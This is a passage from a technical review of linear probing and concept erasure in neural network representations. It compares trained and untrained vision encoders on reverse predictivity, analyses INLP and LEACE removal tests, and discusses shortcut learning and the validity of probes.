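The simulation with two hidden numbers, described earlier, also included untrained networks with random weights. Their ordinary probe score rose steadily with the network's width and was close to 1 at about 100 features. From that width on, the score did not distinguish trained networks from untrained ones.

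Reverse predictivity could distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. It levelled off near 0.2 for untrained networks, compared with 0.99 for networks trained with a strong penalty on large weights. When Kutluozen and colleagues plotted the features, those from trained networks lay on a plane, while those from untrained networks formed a saddle that curved in directions the probe did not use.

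The other scores separated the networks less reliably. In untrained networks, spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at 1,024. In wide untrained networks, transfer to hidden numbers outside the probe's training range also approached the trained level. Dividing reverse predictivity by its ceiling would also hide most of the difference between trained and untrained networks. At a width of 1,024, the top two components of the untrained code held about 25% of its variance, so a raw score of 0.2 is roughly four-fifths of the maximum. The raw score and the ceiling are therefore best read together.

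### Trained and untrained encoders on SVG-World

To test real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of simple drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Every layout comes in two styles, one with a dolphin and a turtle, the other with two horses. Each style has 10,000 images, and the probes predict the 12 numbers that give the positions of the people and animals.

With a fixed ridge penalty, a linear probe on DINOv3's 768-number summary of each image averaged an R-squared of 0.88, against 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. Much of that gap came from the penalty. The untrained features had 14 to 29 times less variance, so the same penalty restricted their probe more, as in the earlier example of a small hue signal. Tuning the penalty for each network raised the scores to 0.91 and 0.66. Reverse predictivity was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for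 the untrained one, and it barely depended on the penalty.

The next table shows scores averaged over the two styles, with tuned penalties. Each cell gives the trained network's score first and the untrained network's second. CLIP is a network that learns to match images with captions.

| Features | Probe R-squared | Reverse predictivity | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation in the other style |
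|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 | not measured | not measured |

The trained DINOv3 does better than its untrained copy on every test. All six vision transformers in the study had higher reverse predictivity than their untrained copies. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretraining adds structure beyond that of random features but falls well short of a linear world model. Larger networks came no closer to one. From the smallest DINOv3 to the largest, the probe's R-squared rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while reverse predictivity fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

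The last two rows of the table make this conclusion less secure. Raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, have about the same reverse predictivity as DINOv3 and reach a larger share of their ceiling, so a high score can come from the images alone. The probe did slightly better on the untrained ResNet-50 than on the trained one, and it also transferred better to the other style. Kutluozen and colleagues left the ResNet-50 out of their main comparison because its untrained normalisation layers had not adapted to the images. Still, it is the closest match in architecture, since SimCLR encoders are usually ResNets.

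### When untrained networks score higher

Reverse predictivity often favoured the untrained network on three standard sets of simple images: dSprites (plain shapes), MPI3D and 3D Shapes (another name for Shapes3D). These are the results for DINOv3:

| Dataset | Probe R-squared: trained | Untrained | Raw pixels | Reverse predictivity: trained | Untrained | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
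| dSprites | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The untrained codes had most of their variance in a few directions. In images of one object on a plain background, attributes such as position, size and colour account for much of the variation between pixels. A random network that stays close to its input preserves this pattern, so its high reverse score isn't a sign of learning. Accounting for the ceiling changes the result on MPI3D, where the trained network reaches 53% of its attainable share and the untrained one 42%.

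The researchers tried three ways of coding the attributes, which differed in whether hues and angles were converted to sines and cosines and whether categories such as shape were included. The choice of coding also affected the results, reversing the comparison in two of the six combinations of model (DINOv3 or CLIP) and dataset (three in all).

The result was clearer on real photographs. On celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, such as hair colour, trained networks reached 28% to 36% of their attainable share, compared with 7% to 11% for untrained networks.

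Kutluozen and colleagues list several limits. The scores apply only to the chosen attributes, and they give little weight to attributes stored in low-variance directions. The researchers have not tested the method on open-ended scenes without a fixed list of attributes. In the simulation, the networks learned from the correct answers, whereas most of the real encoders learned without labels. None of the encoders was a SimCLR model, so the study doesn't show how one would score.

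### Applying the safeguards to the coloured digits

Koyama and colleagues compared SimCLR only with raw pixels and with their own group-lasso encoder. The pixel comparison rules out the trivial explanation that their regression gives low errors on any list of numbers containing the answer. It can't show much more, because the pixel regression probably overfitted. The researchers used default settings and don't say how many images they trained on.

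Results on other images suggest that colour would be easy to read from the pixels with a tuned penalty. On 3D Shapes, where three of the six attributes are hues, a probe on small raw images reached an R-squared of 0.998, and an untrained ResNet-50 reached 0.99, compared with 0.88 for the trained one. Kutluozen and colleagues also tested drawings of a single smiley face. The untrained DINOv3 gave R-squared values above 0.85 for skin colour and for the face's position and size, as good as the trained network's. It failed on small details such as the shape of the mouth, but a coloured digit on a black background is more like the face than the mouth.

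The missing control is a probe on the same ResNet with random weights. It should use the same 512 outputs and the same images, with several random initialisations and a separately tuned penalty for each network. If the untrained network gave an R-squared for colour of about 0.91 or more, the colour result would no longer be evidence that SimCLR's training created a structure. The simplest explanation would be that the architecture preserves colour information and training does not completely remove it. If the untrained network scored much lower, training would have made colour easier to read even while pushing the encoder to ignore it. That would be surprising and would strengthen the case for a hidden structure.

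The two networks could get equal scores and still differ, as in Zhang and Bowman's experiment. Repeating the comparison with probes trained on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images would reveal such a difference. If a probe needs only 100 images on SimCLR features to reach the same score that takes 10,000 on the untrained network's features, SimCLR's training made the information more accessible.

Rotation may be a more informative attribute to test than colour. Adding up the red channel measures redness, but no similar sum measures a digit's angle, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. An untrained network might therefore do much worse on rotation, and a clear advantage for SimCLR would be harder to attribute to the architecture. This comparison requires the corrected angle test, with a single code as input.

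The reverse test would use five attributes ($r$ = 5): the amounts of red, green and blue, and the sine and cosine of the angle. A low score on the whole code would be weak evidence against a hidden structure. SimCLR's loss favours differences between digits over differences in colour, so even a perfectly separate colour block could account for very little of the variance. A fairer test would first subtract each digit's average code over all hues and angles, then measure how much of the remaining variance the five attributes predict.

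A score near 1 on this version, for colour changes and for rotations separately, would be strong evidence for the hidden-structure reading. Each attribute would then move the code in the same way for every digit, and if the ordinary probes also succeeded, a change of basis could separate colour from rotation. An equally high score for the untrained network would suggest that the structure came from the simplicity of the images. A low score would weaken the idea that the code is simple apart from a change of basis, but it would not rule out blocks that turn two or three times as fast as the digit, because the five numbers can't predict those.

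One could also run a version of the transfer test on the digits by fitting the colour and angle probes on 0 to 4 and testing them on 5 to 9, or on coloured letters. If SimCLR's probes kept their accuracy and the untrained network's did not, SimCLR would have learned directions for colour and angle that don't depend on shape. If both sets of probes lost most of their accuracy, their original success would have depended on patterns specific to the shapes they were trained on.

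## Does anything downstream depend on what the probe reads?

A linear probe for colour shows that colour can be read linearly from the features, but not that anything downstream uses it. During SimCLR training, the features go to the projection head. Once the encoder is frozen, they go to whatever classifier someone trains on them. The head or classifier uses colour if its output changes when only the colour part of the features changes.

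Suppose that recolouring a digit moves its features by a vector $d$. The score of a linear classifier with weights $u$ then changes by $u \cdot d$, so the classifier uses colour only if $u \cdot d$ isn't zero. A successful colour probe has weights $w$ for which $w \cdot d$ is large, but $u \cdot d$ could still have any value, including zero.

In the extreme case from *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, probes could read added features that the classifier gave zero weight. SimCLR's projection head comes close to ignoring rotation, which probes could often read from the head's input $h$ but rarely from its output $z$.

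The most direct way to test whether a classifier uses colour is to recolour the image and see whether the output changes. This is easy with digits, but it is seldom possible to change only one attribute of a photograph cleanly, so researchers often edit the features instead.

### How a removal test works

A removal test has five steps:

1. Fit a probe for the attribute on frozen features.
2. Remove the part of the features that the probe reads.
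3. Train a new probe on the edited features and check on new images that it fails.
4. Run the main classifier on the edited features, both with its old weights and after retraining.
5. Repeat the edit with the same number of random directions, because almost any damage to the features can lower accuracy.

If accuracy drops when the classifier keeps its old weights, this suggests that this particular classifier depended on what the edit removed. Retraining the classifier tests whether the task can be done without the removed content.

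If the features are centred on zero, the simplest edit projects out the probe's weights $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

The old probe now gives the same output for every image, but a new one can often find the attribute in another direction. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) therefore repeats the procedure until new probes fail, a method called iterative null-space projection (INLP). After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. This kind of removal test can therefore only show whether anything downstream uses the attribute linearly.

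INLP also has trouble with mixed coordinates. Let $s$ be a number for shape and $c$ a number for colour, unrelated and with equal variance, and let the code be $(s+c,\ c)$. A shape classifier with weights $(1, -1)$ outputs exactly $s$. It needs the second coordinate only to cancel the colour in the first, so recolouring the digit doesn't change its output.

The colour probe has weights $(0, 1)$, so the first round of INLP sets the second coordinate to zero. The shape classifier's output becomes $s+c$, so removing the colour direction has made the classifier sensitive to colour.

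*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, offers a better edit. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average features, which is the same as every coordinate having zero covariance with the class labels. It then gives a formula for the smallest edit that achieves this. For one numerical attribute $c$ with an average of zero, the formula reduces to

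$$h' = h - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat c)}\,\hat c(h)$$

where $\hat c(h)$ is the least-squares probe's prediction. The edit subtracts the predicted colour from each coordinate in proportion to how much colour that coordinate contains. For a quantity such as redness, the guarantee covers least-squares regression.

For the code $(s+c,\ c)$, retrained linear probes would get these R-squared values:

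| Edit | Code that remains | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(s+c,\ c)$ | 1 | 1 |
| INLP, one round | $(s+c,\ 0)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\ 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| LEACE | $(s,\ 0)$ | 0 | 1 |

If the code had been $(s,\ c)$, INLP would have finished in one round without affecting shape. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many dimensions an attribute occupies. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove this for changes of coordinates that lose no information. They also simulated an attribute that was an angle, given as a sine and a cosine. When the angle had its own coordinates, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. When they mixed in unrelated numbers, it averaged 5.75 rounds, even though runs were capped at eight.

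Skewing or stretching the code causes this problem, but turning the axes doesn't, because it preserves right angles. SimCLR's loss allows all of these changes to $h$, since the projection head can compensate for them.

Tests on language models suggest that the choice of edit matters. To remove part of speech from one layer of BERT, an older language model, INLP deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds and still left some of it readable, while LEACE needed to delete only 17 dimensions. INLP damaged the model's word predictions most at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, although probes read part of speech best in earlier layers. Removing an attribute therefore need not matter most in the layer where it is easiest to read. The choice of edit also mattered in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), where one well-chosen projection blocked linear classifiers about as well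 as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the word vectors less.

### Correlated attributes can mislead the test

LEACE still gives a misleading answer when the attribute is correlated with the main task. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of 3s and 5s, with 90% of the 3s in red and 90% of the 5s in blue. Let $y$ be +1 for a 3 and −1 for a 5, let $c$ be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let the features be

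$$(y+\varepsilon,\ c)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A classifier that looks only at the sign of the first coordinate is right 97.7% of the time and ignores colour completely.

INLP first deletes the second coordinate. A new colour probe can predict colour from the first coordinate with 88% accuracy, because most 3s are red. INLP therefore deletes the first coordinate too, and digit accuracy falls to 50%. LEACE alters the features less, but the first coordinate has a covariance of 0.8 with colour, so LEACE changes it to $y+\varepsilon-0.8c$. If the classifier keeps its old weights, its accuracy falls to 69%. Either drop could be mistaken for evidence that the classifier relied on colour, but its weight on colour was zero.

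Fitting the edit on images where colour and digit are unrelated avoids this problem, as does removing only the colour differences among images of the same digit. Both methods leave the first coordinate intact, and accuracy stays at 97.7%. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) describes the same problem with logistic regression, where the fitted direction for an unwanted attribute can include information about the main task.

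*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example from medical imaging. It used frozen features of chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the main task and the presence of a chest tube as the attribute to remove. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so 88% of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung. The scores below give the probability that a newly trained classifier ranks a random image with a collapsed lung above a random image without one, so guessing scores 0.5.

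| Edit | Linear classifier | Network with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.907 | 0.918 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.897 |
| LEACE within each diagnosis | 0.865 | 0.903 |

After ordinary LEACE, the features still contained most of the information about the lung, but a linear classifier could no longer use much of it. About three quarters of the classifier's drop in performance came from comparisons between an image with a tube and one without. The original classifier had probably learned to use the tube somewhat, because its output predicted the tube slightly better (0.909) than the true diagnosis did (0.886). But treating the drop from 0.907 to 0.731 as a measure of how much it used the tube would greatly exaggerate that use.

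The tube itself also remained detectable after LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best detection score fell from 0.870 to 0.771. The pattern was even clearer on celebrity photographs, where the researchers tested 85 pairs of attributes with four encoders. After LEACE, linear classifiers detected the removed attribute in new photographs with average scores of only about 0.54 to 0.55, but nonlinear classifiers scored 0.86 to 0.90. None of the encoders was a SimCLR model.

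A removal test can also go wrong at the first step, if the probe reads something other than what its name suggests. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained linear probes to name the typical colour of an object, such as yellow for a banana, and tested them on kinds of object not seen in training. With DINOv2, the probe was right 77.0% of the time on colour photographs and 43.8% on greyscale ones with equalised brightness. Always guessing the most common colour would score about 14%. The probe had evidently learned what yellow things tend to look like apart from their colour, so removing its direction could hurt an object classifier even if that classifier did not use visible colour. The coloured digits avoid this problem because their hues were random.

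### Does less readable background make a classifier more robust?

Waterbirds is a standard test of whether a classifier relies on shortcuts. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in images whose background is water or land. Waterbirds usually appear over water, so a classifier can do well on average by using the background. Worst-group accuracy exposes this shortcut because it is the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

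*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* compares five ways of training a ResNet-18 on the task, each repeated ten times. For each method, the study chose settings whose validation accuracy and loss were closest to those of ordinary training. These are the averages:

| Training method | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Background probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 59.0% | 88.7% |
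| Narrow bottleneck | 88.3% | 55.2% | 82.1% |
| Information bottleneck | 88.8% | 54.5% | 85.5% |
| Penalty for changing under augmentation | 89.0% | 63.1% | 89.3% |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 88.8% | 60.0% | 89.3% |

The models with the weakest background probes had the lowest worst-group accuracy. If readable background meant reliance on background, they should have had the highest. Across the five averages, the correlation between the last two columns is about +0.83.

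These results are too weak to show that readable background helps. Worst-group accuracy varied a lot between repeats, with standard deviations of 8 to 12 points, so even the gap between 54.5% and 63.1% is only about twice its standard error, and only five methods were compared. But the pattern has a plausible explanation. The two bottleneck methods squeezed the features into about two effective dimensions, compared with 36 for ordinary training. With so few dimensions, bird and background may have to share a direction, and then a classifier can't use one without the other. With more dimensions, the background can be easy for a classifier to ignore even when a probe reads it perfectly.

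*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) describes a contrastive method that made features depend less on a misleading attribute and more on the class. The method reached the best or nearly the best worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Reducing an attribute's influence on the features can therefore improve worst-group accuracy, but a probe's accuracy for that attribute is not a substitute for measuring how the classifier behaves.

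### Equally accurate probes can respond to different things

A probe is itself a classifier, and its output can depend on a nuisance as well as the target. Let $T$ be the target and $N$ a nuisance, each 0 or 1. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) compares the scores $T$ and $T+\alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Both get a perfect ranking score because they rank every image or text with the target above every one without it, but only $T+\alpha N$ changes when the nuisance changes.

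Klein tested this with probes on two language models. One probe had to judge a restaurant review's opinion of the service, and the nuisance was the review's opinion of the food. Klein selected training reviews in which the two opinions agreed 90% of the time, then tested the probe on pairs of reviews that differed only in the opinion of the food. The probe's sensitivity is the resulting change in its score divided by the usual difference in score between good and bad service. A sensitivity of 0 means that the opinion of the food made no difference on average, and 1 means that it mattered as much as the opinion of the service.

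For one model, the probes that were statistically as accurate as the best had sensitivities from 0.54 to 0.83. In another test, 65 of 70 probes were equally good at telling surgeons from nurses, but changing the person's gender moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two occupations. Across all the tests, the rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. Training on data without the correlation removed most of the effect.

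A synthetic test isolates a second cause, which doesn't need any correlation in the data. Klein generated features of the form

$$x = Tu + Nv + \text{noise}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1 in 256 dimensions. As the two directions came to overlap, the sensitivity of standard probes grew by 0.83 to 0.87, while their ranking scores changed by at most 0.03.

If $T$ and $N$ are unrelated, the difference between the average features with and without the target is $u$. A probe that uses $u$ as its weights changes its score by $u \cdot u = 1$ when the target changes and by $u \cdot v$ when the nuisance changes, so its sensitivity to the nuisance is the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$. The probe could avoid the nuisance by using only the part of $u$ at right angles to $v$, but that weakens its signal. At a cosine of 0.8, it would keep only 60% of the signal for the same amount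 of noise, if the noise is equal in all directions.

This geometry and the danger of training a probe on correlated attributes apply to image features as much as to text. The sizes of the effects may differ, because they come from two language models and a simulation with a weak signal, and nobody has measured how far the colour and rotation directions overlap in SimCLR. Klein also measured what a probe's score responds to in the input, not what the language model does with the information. Controlled edits are easier with images, because a program can recolour a digit exactly, whereas Klein needed two further language models to check that each edit had changed only the nuisance.

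### What readable colour means for a later task

Readable colour helps if the later task needs it. A linear classifier can't sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones if the encoder has discarded hue, however many labelled examples it is trained on.

When colour merely correlates with the label, the classifier may use it as a shortcut. In the earlier example of red and blue digits, raising the noise in the first coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 makes shape harder to read. The table shows how, with this noise, the scale at which the encoder stores colour affects a linear classifier fitted by least squares with a ridge penalty of 0.1.

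| What the classifier can use | Usual colour | Unusual colour | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Shape, and colour at full scale | 99.8% | 18% | 92% |
| Shape, and colour at a tenth of full scale | 86% | 82% | 86% |

At full scale, using colour as a shortcut improves the classifier's overall accuracy but makes it fail on blue 3s and red 5s. At a tenth of that scale, the penalty keeps the classifier from using colour much, although an unpenalised probe would read colour perfectly at either scale.

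SimCLR's augmentations influence which attributes become shortcuts. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, studied this mostly with SimSiam encoders, but also with SimCLR. A random crop can cut out the bird and leave the water, which makes a waterbird and a landbird over water hard to tell apart. Using a simplified model of contrastive training, they argue that if augmentations blur the class more often than the background, a linear classifier trained on the features will favour the background, even when all combinations of class and background are equally common. In each of four datasets, they estimated that augmentations blurred the class more often than the misleading attribute.

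Balancing the groups during self-supervised training didn't consistently help, but adding another kind of view, made by pruning the encoder's later layers, improved worst-group accuracy. By the same reasoning, strong colour distortion should make colour a weaker shortcut than background, since it changes colour much more than shape.

A high R-squared for colour therefore doesn't show that SimCLR failed to produce robust features. Robustness here means that predictions stay the same when colour changes, which one can measure by recolouring the test images and counting the predictions that change. Hue was random in the digit experiment, so using it as a shortcut would not have helped the logistic regression identify digits. Koyama and colleagues didn't report whether its predictions changed with colour. Removing red, green and blue from the code with LEACE would be a useful second check. If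 digit accuracy stayed near 61%, as it should after removing three random directions, then the SimCLR code would contain linearly readable colour that isn't needed to recognise the digits.
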